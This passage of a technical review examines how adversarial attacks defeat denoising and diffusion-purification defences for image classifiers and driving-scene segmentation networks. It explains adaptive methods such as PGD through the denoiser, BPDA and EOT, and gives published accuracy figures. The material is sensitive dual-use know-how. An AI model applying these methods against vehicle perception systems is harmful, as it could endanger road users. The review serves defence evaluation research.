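A network's score under any fixed attack is only an upper bound on its worst-case score. An attacker who takes the denoiser into account can always use δ*, the perturbation computed on the bare network, and may find a more damaging one. A poor score under a fixed attack is therefore enough to show that a defence is weak, but a good score may not hold against a better-informed attacker. With DAPAS, the one-step attack at ε = 0.032 still left the defended network 33 points below its own clean score, and an attacker who took the denoiser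 into account could do at least as much damage.

The loss on clean images is the only result that an attacker cannot change. DAPAS lowered the score by 2 points and the Wiener filter by half a point. DriveGuard matched the unguarded network's pixel accuracy of 74.9% on clean simulated streets, with a small loss in IoU. A denoiser affects every frame but helps only on attacked ones, so its effect on the average score depends on how common attacks are. DAPAS raises that average only if more than about one frame in 22 is under the iterated attack, or more than a quarter are under the one-step attack. Attacks on real cars are presumably far rarer, so the case for a denoiser has to rest on how bad the attacked frames would be, which an average score does not capture.

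The test also represents some plausible attackers. Someone might obtain the weights of a published network such as ICNet and compute a universal perturbation in advance, without ever learning that the manufacturer had added a filter. The fixed-attack scores are the relevant ones for that attacker, until the filter becomes known through a leak, a patent or a dismantled car.

An attacker can prepare for filters in general without knowing which one is in use. *Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) studies attacks on networks that draw lane and road-edge maps from camera images. It points out that defences that clean the input all assume a perturbation is high-frequency, confined to small areas or otherwise statistically unlike a natural image. The attack it proposes generates its images with a diffusion model trained on real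 driving scenes, so the altered picture contains no unusual texture for a filter to remove.

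## Attacks computed through the denoiser

An attacker who has a copy of the denoiser can attack it with existing methods. A denoising autoencoder is a neural network, so placing it in front of a segmentation network makes one longer network that still takes the camera frame as input. PGD works on this combined network as it does on any other.

Write $g$ for the denoiser and $f$ for the segmentation network, so that the vehicle computes $f(g(x))$, and let $z = g(x)$ be the cleaned image. The chain rule gives the gradient that the attacker needs:

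$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)),\, y) = J_g(x)^{\top}\, \nabla_z L(f(z),\, y)$$

The last factor is the gradient that a fixed attack uses, but evaluated at the cleaned image. $J_g$ is the Jacobian of the denoiser, the table of rates at which each output value changes with each input value. Backpropagation through the denoiser multiplies by the transpose of this table without computing the whole table. Each attack step needs one extra forward and backward pass through the denoiser.

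The Wiener filter's transpose weakens each frequency in the gradient by the same factor as the filter weakens it in the image. Frequencies that the filter removes almost vanish from the attacker's gradient, so the attacker uses the perturbation budget mainly on frequencies that pass through.

### A two-pixel example

Suppose an image has two pixels, and a scorer computes $3x_1 - 2x_2$. The decision flips if the score moves by more than 5, and the attacker can change each pixel by at most ε = 8. The gradient is (3, −2), so the sign attack raises the first pixel by 8 and lowers the second by 8. This raises the score by 24 + 16 = 40, which flips the decision.

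If a denoiser replaces both pixels with their average $m$, the changes of +8 and −8 cancel, so neither $m$ nor the score changes.

The defended score is $3m - 2m = m$, which is $(x_1 + x_2)/2$. The chain rule gives its gradient directly:

$$\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ -2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

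Both signs are positive, so an adaptive attacker raises both pixels by 8. The average and the score then also rise by 8, and the decision flips.

| Attack | Pixel changes | Undefended score moves by | Defended score moves by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | +8, −8 | 40 | 0 |
| Adaptive | +8, +8 | 8 | 8 |

The denoiser cut the worst case from 40 to 8 and raised the budget needed to flip the decision from just over 1 to just over 5. But the defence fails at ε = 8, even though the fixed test indicated immunity there.

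A real denoiser also cancels some perturbations and passes others. It cannot cancel every perturbation that changes each pixel by at most 8 levels, because 32 such changes in a row can turn any image into any other. A denoiser that cancelled them all would therefore produce the same output for every image.

### Gradients that mislead the attacker

Some defences do not have a gradient that an attacker can follow, so gradient-based attacks fail even though damaging perturbations still exist within the budget. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) named this effect "obfuscated gradients" in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They found three causes and developed a way around each.

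Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence contains a non-differentiable step. Reducing the colour depth to five bits, for example, rounds every value to a grid spaced 8 grey levels apart. The output stays constant between jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. Yet a change of 8 levels is enough to move any value to the next grid point.

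The way around this is backward-pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass and substitutes a smooth function on the backward pass. A denoiser's output is close to its input, so the usual substitute is the identity, whose derivative is 1:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_z f(z)\,\big|_{z = g(x)}$$

Arnab and colleagues handled JPEG compression in this way. Unlike a fixed attack, BPDA takes the gradient at the denoised image, so each step responds to what remains of the earlier steps after denoising. The direction of each step is only approximate, so the attack often needs more steps. Athalye and colleagues also found that the attack became much weaker or failed entirely when the substitute replaced the real defence in the forward pass as well as the backward pass.

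Stochastic gradients come from defences that transform the image at random. A gradient computed for one random draw may not suit the next. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, averages the gradient over $n$ draws $t_i$ of the transformation:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)),\, y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)),\, y)$$

The attacker needs to know the distribution of the random choices, but not the choice that the defence will make next.

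Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a network many times in a loop, so that the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows without limit during backpropagation. An attacker can use BPDA to bypass the loop, or avoid differentiating through the defence by searching only among images that it leaves unchanged.

Neither BPDA nor EOT guarantees a strong attack. In the two-pixel example, BPDA with the identity gives the gradient (3, −2) again, because the linear scorer has the same gradient everywhere. The attacker would still choose (+8, −8), and the defence would still look immune. The identity is a poor substitute for averaging. The exact gradient is easy to compute here and gives the right answer.

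Athalye and colleagues list signs that a test has run into this kind of problem. One-step attacks may do more damage than iterative ones, attacks without gradients may beat attacks with them, or random sampling may find damaging perturbations that the gradient attack missed. Other signs are that a larger perturbation budget does no more damage, or that an attack with no limit on the perturbation sometimes fails. These signs point to a weak attack, whatever the cause of the weakness. The first sign appeared in Arnab and colleagues' results on ICNet, which had no defence.

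### The record with image classifiers

Most adaptive tests of denoisers come from image classification. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference, ICLR, whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the perturbation limits that the designers had set. Three of the broken defences process the image before classification:

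| Defence | Images | Accuracy in the designers' tests (%) | Accuracy under adaptive attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations, including JPEG and quilting | ImageNet | over 60 | 0 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8 | 0 |
| PixelDefend, a generative model that rebuilds the image | CIFAR-10 | 46 | 9 |

Xie and colleagues, who proposed random resizing, had considered an attack over many random choices and dismissed it as computationally impossible. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages gradients over a sample of those choices, was enough to defeat the defence. Quilting, which Bär and colleagues later placed in front of ICNet, is both random and non-differentiable, so Athalye and colleagues attacked it by combining EOT with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). They noted that quilting may be stronger if the attacker does not know exactly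 how the defender does it.

The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make it more robust.

The closest precedent for a driving autoencoder is the high-level representation guided denoiser, the older remedy that Song, Kim and colleagues pointed to. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained it to minimise

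$$L = \| f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \|$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the denoised image and $f_l$ is the output of layer $l$. Their preferred version uses the class scores just before the final probabilities. They trained it on 210,000 attacked images.

The guided denoiser's results looked excellent. Attacks cut the accuracy of the classifier, Inception v3, from 76.7% to 14.5% at ε = 4 and to 14.4% at ε = 16. A denoiser trained on pixel error raised accuracy only to 20.0% at ε = 4 and lowered it slightly to 13.8% at ε = 16. The guided denoiser raised it to 75.2% and 69.2%. By the measure used earlier for driving denoisers, it recovered 98% of the loss at ε = 4. A version of it also won a defence competition with 107 teams.

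All these attacks were fixed in advance, without taking the denoiser into account. Liao and colleagues called them white-box, but acknowledged in a footnote that another established term, "oblivious", was more accurate. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini (2018) then ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together. They needed neither BPDA nor EOT, because the denoiser is differentiable and not random. At ε = 4/255, accuracy fell to 0%, and they could make the classifier output any wrong label they chose.

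Liao and colleagues found that the denoiser's output contained more pixel noise than the attacked image. The denoiser removed part of the perturbation, but it also added a pattern that pushed the classifier towards the right answer. An attacker who differentiates through the denoiser can influence that pattern as well, which may help to explain how the denoiser could fail so completely.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, but passing one did not show that a defence was robust. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although most had already passed such tests. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues used existing techniques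 to target the component each defence depended on, included any preprocessing in the attack and chose a loss that accurately measured the attack's success. No single attack worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so thirteen out of thirteen is not an estimate of the failure rate for defences in general. They also acknowledged that some of the underlying techniques might improve robustness. Still, their results show that surviving the designer's own adaptive attack is fairly weak evidence of robustness.

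*DRIFT* (2025) reports that under PGD with BPDA and EOT, JPEG compression leaves four image classifiers at 0% accuracy, and a defence that combines many random transformations leaves them at 5% to 11%. Its own defence, which also relies on filtering, keeps 54% to 64%. *DIGN* (2026) reports 75.8% on CIFAR-10 for a combination of noise and filtering. The adaptive attack behind that figure, taken from work on an earlier defence, runs for 20 steps, switches off the noise and treats the filter as the identity on the backward pass. The same approximation failed in the two-pixel example. A gradient-free search with up to 5,000 queries per image gave almost the same accuracy, which makes a simple gradient problem less likely. Both defences may be real improvements, but their scores should be treated as provisional until other researchers have attacked them.

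### Adaptive tests on driving scenes

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, cite two defences that denoise a segmentation network's input, one with an autoencoder and one with Wiener filters. They judge that the designers tested these defences only against attacks with limited budgets, and note that similar techniques for classifiers had already failed under stronger tests.

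The criticism applies fully to DAPAS, since Cho and colleagues computed every attack on DeepLabV3+ alone. It is slightly overstated for the Wiener filter, because Kapoor and colleagues included one adaptive test. They attacked ICNet on Cityscapes through each of their filters, using BPDA and a momentum version of the sign-gradient attack with ε = 10 and 20 steps. The combined Wiener filter kept a higher mIoU than any other single filter, and adding non-local means raised the mIoU further.

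That result ranks the filters but shows little about how much any of them protects. Kapoor and colleagues published the scores only as a plot. They class the attack as targeted, which means it aims at chosen wrong labels and need not produce the lowest mIoU. If they treated the filter as the identity on the backward pass, as is usual for denoisers, the attack was weaker than it could have been, because a linear filter has an exact gradient that takes almost no computation.

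No one appears to have published an end-to-end attack on a learned denoiser for driving-camera segmentation, so DAPAS and DriveGuard are apparently untested against the kind of attack that defeated the guided denoiser. Such an attack on DAPAS would not be technically difficult, because every layer of its autoencoder has a usable gradient and an attacker could run unmodified PGD through it.

DAPAS's score would probably fall a long way if attacks were computed through its denoiser. The guided denoiser recovered far more of the performance lost to fixed attacks, and it had trained on real attacks instead of random noise, yet it offered no protection once attacks were computed through it. But a segmentation network might not drop to zero as quickly as a classifier. Croce and colleagues point out that the attacker has to change the predicted labels of 100,000 pixels or more at once, which is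 a much harder optimisation problem than changing one label. A short PGD run could therefore leave part of the score intact even if the defence were worthless.

### How much a road attacker knows

Liao and colleagues argued that white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the weights, are unlikely in practical systems, and that protecting against attackers without the weights is more desirable. Athalye and Carlini answered that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be in place and try to get around it. They noted that even in the usual black-box setting, the attacker may know that a defence exists and lack only its exact parameters.

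Some driving networks are public. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked the public network in OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system in real use, by placing computed patterns over the car ahead in recorded video. For cars within 20 metres, the strongest attack caused an average error of 34 metres in the estimated distance, compared with 0.3 metres for random noise.

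The reply is also hard to reconcile with treating small perturbations as a threat. An attacker who can change every pixel of a frame usually has access to the vehicle's computer, which also stores the weights. An attacker could have that much access without the weights, but that is an odd case on which to base a defence. The main exception is cooperative perception, where the attacker needs no access to the receiving car's software.

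Attackers who place patterns in the scene need no such access, so it is more natural to assume that the defence is secret from them. In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) assume that the attacker cannot alter the digital images, and they try to build secrecy into the defence. For every frame, a network generates the weights of new object detectors from random numbers, so an attacker cannot obtain the current detectors in time. In their stronger test setting, the attacker knows everything except the random numbers. This attacker can still average over them with EOT, so the secrecy makes the attack harder but does not rule it out. Running ten detectors on an embedded computer also cut the frame rate from 66.9 to 5.4 frames per second, so they offer a second mode that starts the ensemble only when a tracked object suddenly disappears.

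For small perturbations, the defenders' reply holds only if attacks work poorly without the target's weights. Arnab and colleagues found early on that iterative attacks transferred poorly, which supported the defenders, but transfer attacks have since become much stronger.

In *SegTrans*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025) assume that a segmentation network uses context, such as a rider above a bicycle, to correct its labels. They argue that a perturbation tuned to the context of the whole image depends too much on how one particular network processes that context. Their attack therefore divides the image into 16 cells, keeps one small random rectangle in each and blacks out the rest. At each step, it adds up the gradients from five such masked copies. The attacker computes the perturbation on their own surrogate network, then uses it against the target network.

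They tested the attack on the 500 Cityscapes validation frames with a budget of 8/255 and ten steps. They report the drop in mIoU, and subtracting it from the clean score gives what the target had left:

| Target (clean mIoU, %) | Surrogate | mIoU left by plain PGD (%) | mIoU left by SegTrans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3+ with ResNet-101 (64.1) | FCN | 19.8 | 3.5 |
| | PSPNet | 25.6 | 9.7 |
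| | DeepLabV1 | 20.6 | 10.0 |
| PSPNet with ResNet-50 (60.6) | FCN | 41.9 | 11.1 |
| | DeepLabV1 | 40.2 | 10.1 |
| | DeepLabV3+ | 44.7 | 12.3 |

Plain PGD leaves PSPNet with about two thirds of its clean score, which would partly support the defenders' reply, but SegTrans leaves it with a fifth. The Cityscapes pairing least favourable to the attack used a surrogate with a large encoder and a target with a small one, and SegTrans still removed 33 of the target's 57 points.

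The comparison with PGD is not quite fair, because SegTrans used more of the same perturbation budget. The signal-to-noise ratios reported by Song, Zhou and colleagues imply a typical change of about 3 grey levels for PGD and 7.5 for SegTrans, so part of SegTrans's advantage must come from larger changes. An older momentum attack, at about 6.4 levels, already brought PSPNet down to 26.9% with the FCN surrogate. This is little comfort to a defender, since all these perturbations stay within 8 levels. It mainly means that tests with plain PGD made transfer look harder than it is.

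The experiment favours the attacker in one respect, because the surrogates and targets all label Cityscapes scenes with the same 19 classes and were presumably trained on the same frames. Attacks could transfer less well to a manufacturer's model that uses its own data and classes.

Song, Zhou and colleagues also tested adversarial training, removing weights from the network, and adding Gaussian noise to the image as defences on Pascal VOC photographs. The mIoU under attack stayed below 40% with adversarial training, and the other two defences barely changed it. They did not test a denoiser, but one might recover a good part of the mIoU that SegTrans removes, since denoisers do well against attacks computed without them. However, an attacker who suspects a denoiser could train one on public street images, put it in front of the surrogate and compute the transfer attack through both. For an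 attacker without the weights, the most important open question is whether the resulting perturbation would also survive the manufacturer's denoiser.

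## Diffusion models as image purifiers

An autoencoder such as DAPAS always turns the same input into the same output, so an attacker with a copy of it can compute exactly what the segmentation network will receive. A diffusion purifier prevents this by adding fresh random noise to every image and then removing the noise with a model that can generate realistic pictures. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method under the name DiffPure and reported that it kept more accuracy under adaptive attack than the best adversarially trained classifiers, but better attacks later erased that lead.

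### Adding noise and taking it away

A diffusion model learns to predict the Gaussian noise in an image, at every level from barely visible to pure noise. To generate a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time, often in 1,000 steps. A purifier starts from the camera image instead and runs only the last part of these steps.

The purifier begins by adding noise up to a chosen level $t$:

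$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\; x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\eta$$

Here $\eta$ is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, drawn separately for every colour value, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. The formula reduces the image's colour values slightly and adds enough noise to keep the overall variance roughly constant.

The purifier then runs the learned reverse process from $t$ back to 0. Each step subtracts part of the noise that the network $\eta_\theta$ predicts, rescales the image and adds a little new noise $\eta'$:

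$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\eta_\theta(x_t, t)\right) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;\eta'$$

where $\beta_t$ is the small amount of noise variance that belongs to step $t$. The image that comes out at the end goes to the classifier or segmentation network.

When $\bar\alpha = 0.9$ and pixel values run from −1 to 1, the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1}$, or 0.32, which is about 40 grey levels. A perturbation of 8/255, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, doubles to 0.063 on this wider scale, and multiplying by $\sqrt{0.9}$ shrinks it to about 0.06. The noise at any single pixel is therefore about five times as strong as the perturbation. DiffPure uses a similar noise level on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. It runs 100 of the 1,000 steps, which gives an $\bar\alpha$ of just under 0.9 under the usual noise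 schedule.

### What the noise drowns

The noise is about five times as large as the perturbation at each pixel, but it mostly cancels when a network sums over many pixels, while the perturbation does not. Suppose the signs of the perturbation are known, and a detector multiplies each colour value by the matching sign and adds up the results. Over $n$ values the perturbation contributes $0.06\,n$, while the noise has a standard deviation of $0.32\sqrt{n}$. The two are equal at about 28 values, or nine or ten pixels. Over a whole CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 values, the perturbation's total is about ten times the noise's standard deviation.

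The added noise does not erase the adversarial pattern, and someone who knows the pattern could still detect it. Purification works if the diffusion model removes the pattern along with the noise instead of reconstructing it as part of the image. This is plausible for a perturbation computed without using the purifier, but an attacker who has the diffusion model can search for patterns that it does reconstruct.

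Nie and colleagues proved two results about the choice of noise level, but neither rules out the perturbation surviving purification. The first shows that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as the noise grows, but it does not establish how close they are at noise levels low enough to preserve the image's content. The second bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one by the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the noise. This limits the harm done by purifying but does not guarantee that the perturbation is gone.

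The noise also hides real objects. In the worked case, a distant pedestrian 3 pixels wide and 8 tall, 15 levels darker than the road behind, gives a signal only about three standard deviations above the noise, even for a detector that knows the pedestrian's exact outline. Small, faint objects can therefore be harder to recover than a weak pattern spread over the whole frame. If the noise makes it unclear whether an object is present, the diffusion model fills in whatever is most likely given the surroundings, which on a road is empty road surface.

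In classification, extra noise reduces clean accuracy only modestly. Raising DiffPure from 75 steps to 100 on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0% and raised accuracy under an approximate attack (BPDA with EOT) from 77.4% to 81.4%. Nie and colleagues found that with still more noise, robust accuracy falls as well, because the purified image no longer shows the right object. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect on a photograph of a panda. The standard model loses the bamboo stick once the noise is about twelve times as strong, relative to the picture, as in the worked case, and the panda itself at about four times that level. An object that fills the frame can remain recognisable under a great deal of noise, which is one reason to be careful about applying these results to street scenes.

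### The first figures and what better gradients did to them

An adaptive attack has to differentiate through the whole reverse process. Ordinary backpropagation runs out of memory because the process has 100 steps, each of which runs a deep network. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation alongside the reverse process, without storing intermediate results. They combined it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and averaged gradients over 20 random draws. DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 8/255, about 5 points more than the best classifier of the same design adversarially trained without extra data.

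Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned the accuracy of the gradients used to attack DiffPure. The adjoint method is exact in theory, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. They instead computed gradients through a "surrogate process", which removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, longer steps so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. The attacker then uses these gradients against the full process. Under PGD with EOT, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with surrogate gradients. Since only the gradient changed, nearly 28 percentage points of the earlier robustness came from errors in the attack.

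They also found that AutoAttack is a poor choice against randomised defences. DiffPure kept 63.6% accuracy under AutoAttack with surrogate gradients, about 17 points more than under PGD. It kept 81.45% under BPDA, which skips the purifier on the backward pass.

*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) keeps the full-length reverse process and saves memory by storing only the intermediate images. It rebuilds the computation one step at a time, takes the gradient, and then discards that step's computation. A second term in the attack loss pushes each intermediate image in the reverse process away from the forward-process image at the same noise level. This term provides gradients partway through the chain, so the attack depends less on a gradient that has passed through thousands of layers.

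The table shows the percentage of attacked images that classifiers labelled correctly after DiffPure had purified the images. Each row uses the same dataset, budget and classifier, but the attacks differ between columns.

| Dataset and budget | Classifier | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients (2022) | DiffAttack (2023) | PGD with EOT, surrogate gradients (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-28-10 | 70.64 | 46.88 | 46.84 |
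| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 71.29 | 45.31 | 51.13 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50 | 40.93 | 28.13 | – |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | WideResNet-50-2 | 44.39 | 31.25 | – |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | DeiT-S | 43.18 | 32.81 | – |

Two groups using different methods got almost the same figure for the smaller CIFAR-10 classifier, so the agreement is unlikely to be an accident. The revision also reverses the comparison with adversarial training. In tables compiled by Nguyen and colleagues, adversarially trained versions of that classifier keep 65% to 66% accuracy under PGD.

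Kang and colleagues also tried two attacks that don't use the defence's gradients. DiffPure kept more than 82% accuracy under these attacks, compared with 89% on clean images. A gradient-free check like the one used for *DIGN* would therefore not have revealed a problem with DiffPure, even though the gradients were badly wrong.

### More draws, and a stricter way of scoring

Every gradient step also depends on the random noise. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much averaging gradients over several noise draws helps the attacker. A 20-step PGD attack reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 69.04% with one draw per step and to 55.96% with ten.

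In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) increased the number of PGD steps and the number of draws at each step until the result stopped changing. They used full gradients, recomputed in segments to save memory (checkpointing), with 200 steps and 20 draws at each, or 4,000 purifications per image. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 45.83%. Doubling the steps or the draws changed it by less than half a point, so the figure looks settled for this kind of attack.

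The result still depends on how one counts a successful attack. Most of these tests purify the final attacked image once and check the label. If a perturbation fools the classifier in one purification run out of ten, a single test will usually count it as a failure, yet an attacker who submits the image ten times succeeds at least once with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) raised this objection in *DiffHammer*, and Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) extended it in *DiffBreak*.

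Kassis and colleagues first found faults in every earlier program for computing exact gradients through a purifier. In one case, rounding made the backward pass call the diffusion model at slightly different noise levels from the forward pass. Some programs ignored some of the routes by which the input affects the output. After correcting the faults, they used AutoAttack to attack DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with the larger classifier and ten purified copies of each image. DiffPure kept 17.19% accuracy if a single wrong label among the ten counts as a success for the attacker, and 39.45% if the classifier takes a majority vote. On ImageNet at 4/255, with WideResNet-50-2 and eight copies, the corresponding figures were 12.11% and 29.69%.

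Neither rule fits a car exactly. A camera delivers about ten frames in half a second, and a purifier would draw new noise for each, so a perturbation that stays in place has many chances to succeed. If the software tracks objects over time, which works rather like a majority vote, one bad label map among ten good ones may do little harm. A car that brakes hard on a single false obstacle is closer to the stricter rule.

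Wang and colleagues argue that averaging the gradient over all the purifier's random draws misleads the attacker, because only some draws are vulnerable, so they target those. Kassis and colleagues reply that accurate gradients can change how the purifier behaves on most draws, so which draws are vulnerable is not fixed. When they reran the targeted attack with corrected gradients, it lowered DiffPure's majority-vote accuracy by 1.2 points, or 3 images out of 256. On another purifier, it did clearly worse than the plain attack, which averages over all draws. The evidence so far favours the plain attack.

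MimicDiffusion, a later purifier, shows how much a faulty gradient can exaggerate a defence's robustness. It generates the output entirely from noise and uses the input only to guide the content. The attacker's gradient has to pass through that guidance, which requires second derivatives that common software switches off by default. The designers' own attack left 92.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Kassis and colleagues restored the missing derivatives, used 128 copies per image, and measured 25.78% accuracy by majority vote and 2.73% by the strict rule.

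### Randomness or denoising

A purifier might be robust because it removes the perturbation, or only because its randomness keeps the attacker from finding one that works. To test which, Liu and colleagues gave the attacker the random numbers as well as the weights. They compared a version of DiffPure that adds noise in both the forward and reverse processes with one whose reverse process is deterministic. Each lost most of its robustness only when the attacker knew all the noise it used. For the version with a deterministic reverse process, this was just the noise added at the start, while for the other it also included the noise added during the reverse process.

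If the attacker knows all the random draws, a diffusion purifier is an ordinary differentiable denoiser, and it fails in much the same way as Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser. Liu and colleagues conclude that diffusion models are weak at removing adversarial perturbations, and that randomness mainly keeps the attacker from finding the best attack direction.

However, part of the apparent benefit of randomness came from weak attacks. In Nie and colleagues' tests, a deterministic reverse process scored 39.86% and the random one 70.64%. Under Li and colleagues' much stronger attack, the deterministic version scored 41.21% and the random one 45.83%. The implementations differ, so the comparison is rough, but the gap shrank from 31 points to less than 5. The original attack seems to have worked properly only on the deterministic version. Li and colleagues also found that a single deterministic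 denoising step was as robust as a hundred, scoring 41.41% with clean accuracy of 91.8%, so most of the reverse process adds almost nothing to robustness.

Hidden random numbers are still a legitimate defence, because a car can draw them from hardware and nobody outside needs to know them. The method works to the extent that no single perturbation within the budget succeeds on most draws. For DiffPure at 8/255, this is true of at most 39% of images, which is the accuracy left under majority voting.

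Both groups tried to improve the denoising by training the diffusion model on attacked images. Li and colleagues point out that DiffPure assumes noisy attacked images look like noisy clean ones. Their model, ADBM, learns a reverse process that starts from the noisy attacked image and ends at the clean one, gradually removing the perturbation along with the noise. On CIFAR-10, it scored an average of 4.4 points higher than DiffPure. However, training on attacked images weakens the method's main attraction, which was that the purifier did not depend on any particular attack.

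### Smooth changes that survive the noise

Adding independent noise to each pixel hides differences between neighbouring pixels but does little to hide broad, smooth changes, because the noise averages out over an area. Natural images also have most of their power in smooth variation, so a diffusion model is likely to preserve it.

Kassis and colleagues built an attack on diffusion purifiers that passes the image through a chain of smoothing filters, with different weights at every pixel, and adjusts the weights until the purified image gets the wrong label. The attack keeps the result looking like the original by using LPIPS, a perceptual measure that compares the features a trained network extracts from two images. Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and zero on ImageNet, even with majority voting. Putting an adversarially trained classifier behind the purifier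 did not help, leaving accuracy at 0.78%.

These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because the attack has no limit on how much it changes each pixel and may change some by far more than 8 levels. But they do undercut the claim that purifiers generalise to unfamiliar attacks. Nie and colleagues had reported 55% accuracy against a different unbounded attack, which shifts pixels slightly sideways, while classifiers trained on ordinary perturbations kept 5%. *TARO* (2026) confirms the weakness, with two standard purifiers scoring 0% on CIFAR-10 under the smooth attack. It reports that its own purifier remains substantially more robust. That purifier also withstood smooth perturbations computed on a DiffPure-style purifier, though transferring an attack this way is a weaker test.

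### Purifiers of 2025 and 2026

Several newer designs try to remove the perturbation while preserving more of the image. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) proposes setting the noise level separately for each image. The diffusion model estimates the score, a vector pointing in the direction that would make the image more probable, and the vector's length determines how much noise to add. Using one fixed level for all images, as DiffPure does, is a special case of this method.

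A street scene would need finer control, since one frame may contain both a wide stretch of road that would remain recognisable under heavy noise and a distant cyclist whom the same noise could erase. Varying the noise by region would address that. But an attacker who knows the rule for setting the noise in each region could try to shape the perturbation so that the purifier adds little noise to the regions the attack depends on. Tests would therefore have to use attacks that take the rule into account.

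Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, blur the image and then sharpen it. On CIFAR-10, a filter averages blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, and a diffusion model made for super-resolution restores the detail over 15 steps. Their defence is "gradient-free" because it computes no gradients, but the term places no restriction on the attacker. They report accuracy of 80.86% under PGD with EOT at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 with the smaller classifier, and 66.87% at 4/255 on ImageNet, far above every revised figure for DiffPure.

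The attack used to produce those numbers took gradients through the diffusion model only. Dai and colleagues say they left out the blurring step because their code for it blocks gradients. But blurring is a weighted average, which has an exact gradient, so this attack has the same flaw as the failed one in the two-pixel example. The 80.86% figure could drop substantially if the attack included the blurring step.

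NADD, a purifier by Nguyen and colleagues, adds far more noise than DiffPure. To keep the image recognisable, each early step of the reverse process also pulls the result towards a target, which is the input image plus a random offset of limited length. The target lies in a ring around the input, near enough to preserve the content and, Nguyen and colleagues hope, far enough away not to restore the perturbation.

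The pull towards the input is risky because the input contains the perturbation. When Nguyen and colleagues let the pull continue to the end, robust accuracy fell almost to zero, so they switch it off for the last part of the process. On CIFAR-10 the best offsets had a length of at most 1, whereas a perturbation of 8/255 at every value has a length of about 1.7 even on a scale from 0 to 1. The offsets can therefore hardly provide the protection alone, and much of it must come from the steps after the pull ends and from the added randomness.

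NADD reached 44.23% on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, tested on 512 images. Nguyen and colleagues present this as a record and a gain of 2.07 points. The comparison may mix attacks, because Dai and colleagues list the same figures for the two rival purifiers, 38.71% and 42.15%, as results under PGD with EOT, which is usually the harder test for a randomised defence. On CIFAR-10, NADD scored 71.09% under AutoAttack but 59.52% under PGD with EOT. The second figure is about 13 points above DiffPure's under the same type of attack but still below adversarial training's. Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks designed around the noise amplification and the correction step to future research. Given what happened to MimicDiffusion, such attacks should at least include the direct route from the input to the target.

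### When every pixel has to come back

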